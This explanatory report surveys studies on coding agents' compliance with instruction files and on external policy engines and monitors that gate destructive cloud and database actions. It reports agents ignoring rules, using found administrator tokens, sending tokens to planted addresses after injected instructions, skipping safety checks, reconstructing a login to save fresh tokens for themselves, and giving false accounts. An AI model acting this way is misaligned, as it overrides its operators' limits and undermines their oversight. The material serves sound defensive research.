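Rules about production tend to be conditions ("if a freeze is on, change nothing") or prohibitions ("never delete a production volume"). In this experiment, those forms did worse than a direct order with every model, although not every difference was statistically significant. However, the prohibition that Tsuchida and colleagues tested was effectively an order, since the agent could obey it only by adding something. Obeying a true prohibition means leaving something alone, which may be easier. They also tested only one sentence for each style, so the specific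 wording may explain some of the difference.

The difference between models is harder to dismiss, because Opus 5 followed the file in most sessions while the same file had almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder-Next. A company whose engineers use several agents cannot assume that one AGENTS.md will restrain all the agents equally.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) compared the instruction files of real open-source projects with the changes that agents then made. A language model wrote scripts to check compliance, and 2,053 of the 14,902 extracted instructions could be tested against at least one commit, a recorded set of changes. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none and 8.3% in only some, so mean compliance was 59.8% while the median was 100%.

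Small samples exaggerate the split between instructions that agents always followed and those they never followed. More than a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other. The scripts used to check compliance are a more serious concern. One of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand and found that only 67 implemented the instruction correctly. A faulty script may well return the same wrong answer for every commit, so some of the "always" and "never" results could be measurement errors.

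The study provides little evidence about operational limits. Only 18 of the 2,053 instructions concerned security. Commits record changes to files, so an agent that deleted a storage volume or deployed during a freeze might leave no trace in them. Voria and colleagues give the milder example of an instruction to run a code checker. The instruction is clear, but nobody can verify from the files afterwards that the agent followed it.

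### Rules that ask the agent to stop

Some open-source projects forbid contributions made with AI, while others require contributors to disclose AI use or leave certain steps to a person. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) collected 455 such rules from 102 communities and tested whether agents follow them. Compliance was low and uneven. The harness loads AGENTS.md automatically, but agents opened other files containing the rules, such as contributing guidelines, in only 3.5% of runs.

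Agents can't follow rules they never read, but they also broke rules they were given. According to Tsuchida and colleagues, who cite this study, all four models had 0% compliance with rules that called for rejecting the contribution, and putting the rule's exact text in the prompt did not help.

A ban of this kind is more like a freeze than a marker comment is. An agent can add a comment and still finish the job, but to respect a ban or a freeze, it must tell the user that it will not do what they asked. The analogy is imperfect because an open-source project is a third party to the conversation, whereas Fernhill's freeze comes from the engineer's employer. Still, the result suggests that a direct request can outweigh a written rule even when the model has both in its context.

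### A rules file tested against a gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare an instruction file with a gate, a filter that blocks and logs forbidden requests before they reach a service. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before the first run. The agents included some of the newest models in these studies: Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex CLI, a Gemini Flash model in Gemini CLI and a DeepSeek model in OpenCode. They worked with no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts throughout.

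Three of the agents met four kinds of boundary. Gemini CLI did not, because the prepaid credit for it ran out.

- **Refused request.** A service refuses the agent's request, and an old route marked "do not use" would complete the job.
- **Destructive shortcut.** The agent's token does not work, a more powerful token lies in a file that the task does not need, and the documentation describes an administrative route that destroys data.
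- **Planted instruction.** Text in the project or in a reply from the service tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- **Planted package.** A project file recommends an invented software package for a job that needs none.

For these tests, the rules file had one additional rule about the relevant boundary. Each boundary had five projects, for 15 runs per condition.

Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. Because of a script error, they ran only with the gate at the first three boundaries. No forbidden request could succeed there, so the study cannot show whether the file would have kept agents from crossing. The package test never involved a gate, and no agent added the package in either condition. Each condition also had only 15 runs, fewer than the minimum of 20 Dhuri had set in advance, and the analysis returned no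 verdict on any of the four boundaries.

The gate's log recorded forbidden requests in 5 of 90 gated steps, three without the rules file and two with it. All five steps involved OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in 60 steps. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in three of those. One of the seven was a Codex CLI run, in which the agent sent its token to the planted address.

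Whether agents respect limits they only read is hard to settle because they so rarely try to cross them. If agents without a boundary file try in 3 of 45 runs, an experiment would need more than a hundred runs per condition to show a reliable difference, even if the file prevented every attempt.

The use of found tokens did change with the file. Without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs at the destructive boundary, much as the agent at PocketOS had done. With the neutral file, it did so in four of five. With the rules file, which forbade using any credential not given for the task, no found token reached the service, but in one of the five runs the agent sent seven forbidden requests, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked them all, and the agent then reported that AGENTS.md required a second person's confirmation,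 which it did not have. Five runs per condition are too few to establish an effect, but this is the study's most direct evidence that a written rule can influence what an agent does at a boundary.

The file had its largest effect on ordinary programming. On tests that the agents could not see, Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The drop came from obeying a rule that required an idempotency key, a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, for any operation a client might retry. Another rule required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked, but Codex CLI gave priority to the first and demanded a key on routes where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. More than half of the hidden tests failed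 in 11 of the 36 steps even though Codex CLI, whose own tests had passed, declared the work finished.

Dhuri did not intend the two rules to conflict, and concedes that Codex CLI's reading was defensible, since the file also said to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. Codex CLI scored 100% with the neutral file, so the rules caused the loss, not the extra text. Dhuri cites related work by Xu and Wu, in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. An agent can therefore do harm by following an instruction file as well as by disobeying it.

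### What carries over to production

Only some of these studies tested limits whose breach could cause damage. UnderSpecBench, SABER and the experiments on stated scope did, but they used warnings, requests and scope statements rather than standing files. McMillan tested standing files, as did Tsuchida and colleagues, but only with a comment whose absence would do no harm. Voria and colleagues looked mostly at coding conventions. Dhuri combined a standing file with real boundaries, but the script error removed the comparison that mattered.

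The compliance rates for marker comments should not carry over to rules such as a ban on deleting production volumes. An agent can break the marker rule by forgetting the comment in any function it writes, whereas deleting a volume takes a specific step that most tasks never call for. Models may also take a rule about customer data more seriously than a rule about comments. Dhuri's low number of attempts is consistent with both points.

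Some of the patterns are more likely to carry over. The same text affected models very differently, both in the marker experiment and at Dhuri's boundaries. Agents may also be especially likely to break rules that conflict with their task. The agents in the contribution study ignored bans, and the models in SABER usually carried out the request despite the warning. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' scope statements told the agent which objects the task covered, so the agent could comply and still finish. A sentence that limits a clean-up job to staging is therefore a better candidate for an instruction file than a freeze, which requires the agent to abandon the task.

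Newer models appear to respect written limits better, though the evidence is uneven. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made no forbidden request behind Dhuri's gate, and Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed within every scope that Yang and colleagues stated. But GPT-5.5 made out-of-scope changes in 54 of 128 tasks when nobody stated the scope, so a recent model can still misjudge a scope it has to infer. The SABER figures come from older models on deliberately hazardous tasks and do not show how the newest models would respond to a warning in a README.

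Dhuri also cites two studies that test prompt instructions more directly, one against enforcement and one against attacks. ContextCov, a tool that turns rules from AGENTS.md into checks outside the model, achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. In the SkillShield study, security instructions in the prompt reduced successful attacks but did not eliminate them.

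### Obedience over many actions

A rate that sounds high for one action can be inadequate for a day's work. If an agent obeys a rule with probability p each time it could break it, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it gets through n occasions without a violation is:

P(no violation) = pⁿ

If an agent obeys a limit on 99% of its actions, and each action is independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 actions without a violation. That chance drops below one half after 69 actions. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 actions without a violation, the agent would need to obey about 99.99% of the time.

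Only actions that could break the rule count towards n, so listing files doesn't count under a ban on deletion. For Fernhill, 100 relevant actions might be several months of work for one agent, or a day's work for many. The 99% is also an illustration, since none of these experiments measured obedience per action for a production limit.

The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can prove. Each of Yang and colleagues' agents completed 128 tasks with a stated scope and proposed no out-of-scope action. If the tasks were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% per task, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent would have about a 90% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 tasks. The true rate may be far lower, but 128 tasks are too few to show that.

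All of these calculations assume that violations occur independently, which is doubtful. Voria and colleagues found that agents tend to follow a given instruction either always or never. Suppose that an agent understands a rule correctly in 99 of 100 sessions and obeys it throughout, but misreads it in the remaining session and breaks it with every action. Average obedience is still 99%, but the chance that a session of 100 actions has no violations is also 99%, rather than the 37% expected if violations were independent. Having the violations in one session makes no difference for a marker comment, where only the total matters, but it is better for a database, where the first deletion may do all the damage.

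A decline within sessions has the opposite effect. Suppose obedience starts at 99% and its odds fall by 5.6% with each action, the average decline McMillan measured for the marker comment. The chance of 25 actions without a violation is then about 58%, compared with 78% if obedience stays at 99%. A short trial would miss most of that difference because the early actions are the most reliable.

Failures can also trigger or repeat one another. Dhuri's gate blocked 11 requests, which came from five steps, and seven of the requests came from a single run in which the agent kept trying after the first refusal. Across sessions, agents that share a model and an instruction file can misread the file in the same way. Codex CLI applied the idempotency rule too broadly in 6 of its 12 projects, so running more copies of the same agent would have multiplied the error without independently checking it.

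## How a check outside the agent works

A policy engine applies the rules mechanically to each requested action and returns allow, ask or deny, so the result does not depend on how any agent interprets the rules.

### One request on 21 December

Fernhill's freeze began on the evening of Sunday 20 December 2026. On Monday morning Tom Hale, an engineer at the shop, asks an agent to free some disk space. The model finds a volume that looks unused and asks to run a command that would delete it. The command identifies the volume only by its serial number.

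The enforcement point holds the command before it reaches the cloud provider. The policy engine now needs a value for each of the four parts of a rule, and it should not take those values from the model. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, treat the model's description of a call as a proposal and accept each attribute only from a source that the surrounding system controls. For Tom's request, the engine could collect these values:

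| Attribute | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An agent working for Tom Hale | The login session |
| Action | Delete | The definition of the tool or API call |
| Object | A volume in production | The cloud provider's record for the serial number |
| Environment | 21 December, 10:15 UTC | The policy engine's clock |

If the model believes that the volume belongs to staging, its belief has no effect on the third row.

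The engine then tests every rule against these values. The deletion rule returns "ask Joan Pereira" and the freeze returns "deny". Let D be the set of answers from all the rules that match. The strictest answer wins:

```
decision = deny      if D contains deny
           ask       if D contains ask but not deny
           allow     if D contains only allow
           default   if D is empty
```

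Here D contains both ask and deny, so the engine refuses. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure with only allow and deny. It proves in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the order of the rules does not affect the result and that adding a permissive rule cannot cancel a denial. An engine that stopped at the first matching rule would lack both properties. Fernhill's file lists the deletion rule first, so such an engine would ask Joan, and her approval would allow the deletion during the freeze.

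The command does not run, and the model receives a refusal instead of its output. The refusal should give the rule and the time the freeze ends, so that the agent can tell Tom when to try again. When a request needs Joan's approval, the engine should evaluate it again once she replies, because the facts may have changed. If an agent asks at 17:50 on 20 December and Joan approves at 18:10, the freeze will have begun in between.

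Finally, the engine logs the request, the attributes it used, the rules that matched and the decision. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes such a log, kept outside the agent's reach in a format that exposes later tampering. An investigator then doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account, which was false in the Replit incident.

### When no rule matches or no answer comes

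If no rule matches an action, the check applies a default. Fernhill allows the action, while Omega, Bodea and colleagues' system, refuses any tool that its policy does not list. Allowing by default lets through anything the rule writers forgot, while refusing by default also stops harmless work. In a comparison in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Progent, which permits only listed tool calls, blocked 47 of 80 harmless runs.

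Missing information is harder to notice than a missing rule. If the provider's lookup fails, the engine cannot determine which environment the volume belongs to. Some engines treat any fact they cannot establish as false. In such an engine, neither of Fernhill's two rules would match, because both cover only objects in production, and the default would allow the deletion. Fernhill can prevent this by making the rules cover every volume not known to be in staging. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' system blocks any call for which it lacks the required evidence.

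The policy engine can also go down. The enforcement point must then either fail open, which lets every action through, or fail closed, which stops them all. Microsoft describes an incident in which the model made this choice. The company's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud systems, had instructions to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

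Failing closed would have prevented that, but if the policy engine fails during a wider outage, failing closed also stops the agent that might have repaired the outage. Fernhill could fail closed for changes and open for reads, so an agent could at least diagnose the problem. Fernhill would then have no check on who reads the customers table until the engine recovered.

### The reference monitor

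Security engineers call a check of this kind a reference monitor if it meets three conditions, which go back to a planning study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972:

- It checks every relevant action.
- The program that it controls cannot alter or disable it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

The first condition fails whenever an agent has a second route to the same effect. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel, and closed the gap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that its system, FORGE, enforces its rules, but only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action. The guarantee also requires that the facts given to the engine describe those actions accurately, which matters just as much in practice.

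Microsoft's first design didn't meet the second condition, because it ran the harness and the model's code on the same machine. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for its own use. Microsoft now runs the model's code in a separate virtual machine, and the agent cannot reach the policy from there. The virtual machine doesn't hold real credentials either. A proxy outside it adds credentials to outgoing requests, and each credential is valid for one tool call to one destination.

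The third condition is the hardest to meet. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of Tether's rule evaluator, but Tether also relies on the operating system, the software that traces each command, a network proxy and the code that infers what a command did. They had another agent attack Tether, and 40% of its attacks on the earliest version succeeded. The attacks exposed gaps, including some in the tracing that a proof about how the rules combine would not have revealed. The researchers repaired these gaps, and no attack succeeded against the third version.

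### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider characterised the enforceable ones in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a result on which both Li and colleagues and Sistla and colleagues build. Schneider considered a monitor that watches a run step by step and can stop it. The monitor knows only the steps so far, so it may stop a run only if the next step would break the rule whatever happened afterwards. The rule must therefore be what computer scientists call a safety property. If P is the rule and σ a run that breaks it, then:

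σ has a finite beginning τ such that every continuation of τ also breaks P.

A ban on changes during a freeze fits this definition because the first change breaks the ban, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

The monitor cannot enforce the rule "The agent must eventually delete every temporary volume it creates." However long a volume has existed, the agent might still delete it in the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. Fernhill could instead enforce a related rule that forbids the agent from creating a volume while it has one more than an hour old. The monitor can check this whenever the agent asks for a new volume, though it still cannot make the agent delete the old one.

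Schneider's limit also excludes rules that compare one run with another. To check that the customers table did not influence a public status page, a monitor would have to compare the page with what the agent would have written if the table had held different data. Monitors approximate such rules by tracking data from step to step, but they then also block some harmless actions.

### Where the check can sit

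An enforcement point can sit at several places between the model and the data. Each gives it a different view of the request.

| Place | What a check there can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool call, the conversation and the user's request | Steps inside a script, and programs that run outside the harness |
| Tool proxy | The name and arguments of each call, from every agent that uses the proxy | Actions through a shell or a direct connection |
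| Cloud API | Every request to the provider, and the environment each resource belongs to | The task, and often whether an agent or a script sent the request |
| Database | Each statement, the tables it affects and the account that sent it | Anything that happens beneath the database, such as the deletion of its volume |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections, including those a script opens | The meaning of an encrypted request or a database query |

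The harness has the most information about the task and is the natural place for a limit such as "staging only". It has less information about what a command will do. In an example from Li and colleagues, a script created an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check in between. Their monitor, VIGIL, detected only a single call to the script and missed the violation. Rules that match the text of a command are weaker still, because many different commands can have the same effect.

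As in the PocketOS accident, the deletion of Tom's volume would be most visible at the cloud API. A database permission would not prevent it, because the provider can delete the volume without going through the database. A monitor in the operating system might detect only an encrypted connection to the provider. Tether, for instance, currently decrypts such traffic only for the simulated services in its tests.

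A statement that empties a table is best checked at the database, which can identify the table affected, because the cloud API may never receive the statement. Tether does not model database queries and can control them only by refusing any connection to a database, which does not work for an agent whose job is to maintain one. A company whose agents use both a cloud API and a database therefore needs more than one enforcement point, even if all of them take their rules from the same specification.

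### Languages and engines

Organisations can write such rules in general-purpose policy languages. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. Cedar is Amazon's language, and the AWS gateway uses it. Cedar evaluates each request using only that request's attributes, not earlier requests, which is enough for Fernhill's two rules. Palumbo and colleagues note that Cedar's method of evaluating rules has been formally verified.

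Researchers have also built languages specifically for agents. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. VIGIL checks each call against everything the agent has done so far, so its rules can require one step to come before another. Three other systems, Omega, FORGE and Tether, show how much an engine's design affects the rules people can write.

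**Omega** checks messages from an agent to its tools and to other agents. Bodea and colleagues use this rule for a payment tool:

```
p :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, servers_allowlist)
     ∧ functionIs("transfer") ∧ userAllows("transfer")
```

In the rule, `:-` means "holds if" and `∧` means "and". The rule permits a call if it goes to a listed server, requests the transfer function and has the user's consent. Omega translates the rule into Rego, and Open Policy Agent checks the fields of the message against it. Fernhill could replace "transfer" with "delete_volume", but `userAllows` would send the consent request to Tom, who started the task, and not to Joan. Omega's published list of conditions doesn't include a named approver or a date, so Fernhill would need to extend the language for both of its rules.

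**FORGE** uses Datalog, a language that computer scientists developed for querying databases. One of its example rules requires approval for protected calls:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The comma means "and", so the engine denies action `a` if it is a protected call and has no approval. Before each action, FORGE gathers facts about the action, the identity behind it and the earlier events that may have influenced it. It then works out everything that follows from those facts and the rules. With a finite set of facts, this process always ends and gives the same answer. Fernhill could define `HasApproval` to require an approval from Joan that belongs to the current session. If the record of that approval goes missing, FORGE treats the approval as absent and denies the call.

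**Tether** does not try to predict a command's effects from its text. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command asks the operating system to do, and holds any network request at a proxy. It translates the record into abstract actions, of which there are eleven, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading. If the rules allow all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them. This simplified rule from Sistla and colleagues restricts uploads:

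```
on uploadNet(src, dest)
if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
then allow else deny
```

The expression `σ[src, content]` looks up the sensitivity label of the file's content, and `⊑` means "no more sensitive than". Tether updates these labels as data moves between files. The rule applies to both a shell command and a Python script that uploads the file on its tenth line. A check in the harness could easily miss the script's upload.

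### Tests against attackers

Most evaluations of these engines use an attacker. In the tests of Omega and FORGE, researchers planted hostile instructions in material the agent read. The recorded runs for Tether came from agents that had both an ordinary task and a harmful side task.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Useful work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Five kinds of attack with simulated tools | 90–100% without the policy, 0% with it | Correct tool calls under attack rose from 71.2% to 81% | 39.8 ms per check |
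| FORGE | AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, five times over | 14.1% without FORGE, 0.9% with it | Completed ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Average run rose from 5.93 s to 7.70 s |
| Tether | Replays of 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless runs | 0% with Tether | Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | No figure, but tracing slowed the tests noticeably |

Omega's perfect score is the least informative of the three because Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each kind of attack. The test shows that the engine applies a suitable rule when it has one, but not that anyone would have thought of that rule beforehand. For one of the five kinds, the score also depends on the user refusing the agent's request. The rise in useful work is plausible, since a refusal can send a misled agent back to its original task, but the researchers did not measure how the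 policy affects sessions without an attack.

FORGE's protection substantially reduces the number of ordinary tasks completed. A much simpler defence, in which a language model selects the permitted tools from the user's request, let 3.1% of attacks succeed and completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks. FORGE stopped most of the remaining attacks but completed about 11 percentage points fewer tasks. With stricter rules, the same engine let 0.6% of attacks succeed and completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks, so the difference from FORGE's result comes from the choice of rules.

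Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which Tether could model every action. They estimate that 20% to 30% of all the runs they could replay depend on the meaning of content, such as harmful code in a file the agent may edit, and that no formal monitor could judge those runs. They also refined their policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so a new set of tasks would probably produce more errors. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved an edit to a protected file that the task had not called for. A person might well have wanted to know about those edits, so an "ask" rule would have been better than a refusal.

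Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each action, on the same runs. It caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. Given Tether's policy as text, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but missed about one in nine harmful runs. A language model may therefore be less disruptive than Tether, but the researchers point out that text that misleads an agent can also mislead the model reviewing its actions.

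Zhang and colleagues designed a check that tests whether an agent stays within its original task, even when it has permission for each separate call. In their example, a user asks for free slots in a calendar, and the agent also searches the user's email. The check caught all 1,008 artificial workflows that it should have blocked, while the best simpler check missed 509. However, they had built those workflows around the kinds of violation they designed the check to catch. On plans written by a language model, the check stopped 92.8% of the violations, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative.

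### Tests of honest mistakes

The accidents at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club involved no attacker, and neither did the four incidents Microsoft describes. Tests in which the agent simply makes a mistake are therefore closer to Fernhill's problem than tests with an attacker, but there are fewer of them.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents must follow long written policies on matters such as refunds and cancellations. Every agent had the policy in its prompt, and the comparison was between runs with and without FORGE enforcing a Datalog version of it. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. A typical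 check took less than a millisecond.

The gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked something. The researchers ran each airline task four times with each model. In the 33 combinations of task and model with at least one blocked action, success was 31.1 percentage points higher than without FORGE. The agent received the reason for the refusal and could correct itself. The same engine reduced useful work in AgentDojo, and the difference may come from the nature of the rules. An airline agent that cancels a booking against the policy has failed its task anyway, so a rule that stops it doesn't prevent any useful work. A freeze, however, blocks work that somebody wants done.

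In a second test, agents had to register before querying a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, no unauthorised query went through, and the agents still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs. The average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, mainly because agents tried the query first and registered only after it was refused.

Li and colleagues compared several engines on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Only some of these runs contained planted instructions, so the comparison mixes attacks with the agents' own mistakes.

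| System | Violations found (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Many of these violations involved several steps, which VIGIL's rules can describe but the other two engines' rules mostly cannot. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec found 290 violations and VIGIL found 298. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. A language model used almost all of that time to turn the written rules into formal ones, and the check itself took 0.27 seconds.

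VIGIL also found violations in ordinary use of published "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. It raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one case, the skill's instructions required the agent to stop immediately if a Databricks command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check did not return an acceptable version, but the agent continued. The researchers had replaced the external tools with stand-ins, so no real deployment was at risk while VIGIL identified the calls it would have blocked.

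The main contrary evidence also comes from tau2-bench. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and counted how often an agent changed the database when the task called for no change. Without gates, this happened in 11.1% of episodes overall, with rates of 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop. Im then added gates in three stages. The first only recorded objections, the second asked the agent to try again but let the last attempt through, and the third could block a change.

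Even the third stage did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. With GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, 11 pairs of episodes had a forbidden change only without the gates and 4 had one only with them, but this difference could be due to chance. With GPT-4.1, there were 9 of each. On shop tasks with GPT-4.1, the gates turned 17 correct outcomes into failures and 4 failures into correct outcomes, but this difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

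These gates used GPT-4.1 mini, not a rule engine, to decide whether a change was justified. The model received an extract of the conversation that included only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode the order's status appeared at character 950, so the extract omitted it and the gate rejected a legitimate change five times. In another, the extract omitted the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Im traced the fault in these two episodes but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains.

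The study is therefore weak evidence against rule engines, but it shows how a gate can fail. A rule engine given the same incomplete facts could make the same mistake. For example, FORGE's approval rule would refuse every protected call if the approval records never reached the engine. FORGE's success on the same benchmark does not refute Im's result, because Palumbo and colleagues used stronger models and measured completed tasks, whereas Im measured forbidden changes.

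Im's study also gives a reason to prefer explicit rules to a language model's judgment. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 episodes. GPT-4.1 mini, judging the transcripts, approved all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 when it had the policy, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the reviewers considered entirely correct.

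There is less evidence from production. Microsoft has run its agent for a year but does not publish how many actions its controls have stopped, or how many of those were harmless. Its current rule lets the agent read freely, holds every change for a person's approval and blocks deletions. Microsoft considers this safe but too blunt, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as shutting down a critical one. It is building a separate guard, which it calls the least settled part of its design. The guard would score each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes run without a person's approval.

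## Rules for destructive operations

Microsoft's current rule blocks every deletion, so the software enforcing it only has to recognise deletions. Fernhill's rule requires Joan Pereira's approval only in production, so its policy engine also has to determine what an action would destroy and, ideally, whether anyone could recover it.

Reviewers don't always agree on which actions are destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models read the source code of tools that agents can call and label each one. The models agreed on 89% of the tools. Two people then labelled a sample of 60 and were confident about 56. They disagreed with the models on five tools, and in each case the models had labelled an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless.

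One of Fernhill's volumes, which holds the original photographs of every product, is a hard case. An engineer created it for staging and tagged it `environment: staging`, and staging still attaches it when a test needs pictures. For some months, production has also attached it for a few minutes each night to make the smaller copies that customers see. One morning, when nothing is using the volume, Tom Hale's agent asks to delete it to free disk space. The table shows how four methods handle the request.

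| Method | Result for the photo volume |
|---|---|
| Match the command's text | The harness pauses the usual delete command, but not a script or web request with the same effect |
| Read the tool's hints | The harness pauses the call if it acts on hints, or if it asks about every call |
| Inspect the planned change | The engine finds the deletion, but the tag leads it to treat the volume as staging and allow it |
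| Protect the resource | The provider refuses the deletion by any route, if somebody has switched protection on |

### Matching the command's text

The simplest method compares each command with a list. *CARE* (2026), a checker for shell commands, sorts about 250 command names into nine classes and gives each class a risk weight. Listing files has a weight of 0, copying them 0.15, fetching data with `curl` 0.40, gaining administrator rights with `sudo` 0.75, and formatting a disk 1.00. Unlisted names get 0.35. Since one name can cover many actions, CARE also checks the arguments of some commands, such as `docker` and `find`.

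The arguments matter for cloud tools because `aws ec2 describe-volumes` and `aws ec2 delete-volume` both begin with `aws`, but only the second destroys anything. A deletion sent directly to a provider's API with `curl`, much like the one at PocketOS, would start with the same weight as a download made with `curl`.

Fernhill could write an "ask" rule for `aws ec2 delete-volume`, which would pause the deletion of every volume, including the photo volume. Fernhill could not then exempt staging with a narrower "allow" rule, even if the command named the environment, because according to Anthropic a more specific rule does not take priority.

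Users also create gaps in these rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing any shell command. If Tom has such a rule, his agent can delete the volume from a Python script without a permission prompt.

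### Hints that a tool declares about itself

An agent can also reach the cloud through an MCP server, which offers named tools such as `delete_volume`. The server can attach four hints to each tool, which a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint` means that its changes may remove or overwrite something instead of only adding to it. The default is true.
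- `idempotentHint` means that repeating the same call is safe. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside systems. The default is true.

A tool without hints counts as destructive. However, the server's developer supplies the hints, and a tool declared read-only can still delete files. The Model Context Protocol specification *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

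When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Part of the answer is that one kind of error is worse than the other. A harness that wrongly treats a tool as destructive shows the user a needless prompt, but one that wrongly treats a tool as read-only may skip a necessary prompt. The maintainers recommend using hints to decide when to ask the user, and network controls or sandboxes to provide guarantees.

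A hint also applies to every call to a tool. `delete_volume` has the same hint whether the agent passes it the photo volume or an empty test volume, and a tool that runs database queries has the same hint whether the query lists orders or drops the table. A working group on the protocol is considering whether servers should supply some hints at call time.

Many servers omit the hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers drawn at random from those in the official registry that run locally from one package system. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no hints. Developers seem to decide whether to include hints for a whole server rather than for each tool, since 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had none.

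Most harnesses would ignore the hints anyway. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source harnesses and development kits handle an ordinary MCP call. By default, 32 had no approval step. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing because the software either required approval regardless of the hint or never required it. Codex CLI was the exception, using the hints to decide whether to require approval.

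Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the servers' destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. The developer of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server can ask the user a question through the harness, but 130 of the 168 tools that do this by default can still run when the harness cannot relay the question.

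Some servers accept a confirmation flag, such as `confirm=true`, but the model can set it by itself, so the flag is only an advisory rule. In one test, agents read planted text with instructions to delete a note but no mention of the flag. In 127 of the 169 runs in which a model tried the deletion, it set the flag and succeeded.

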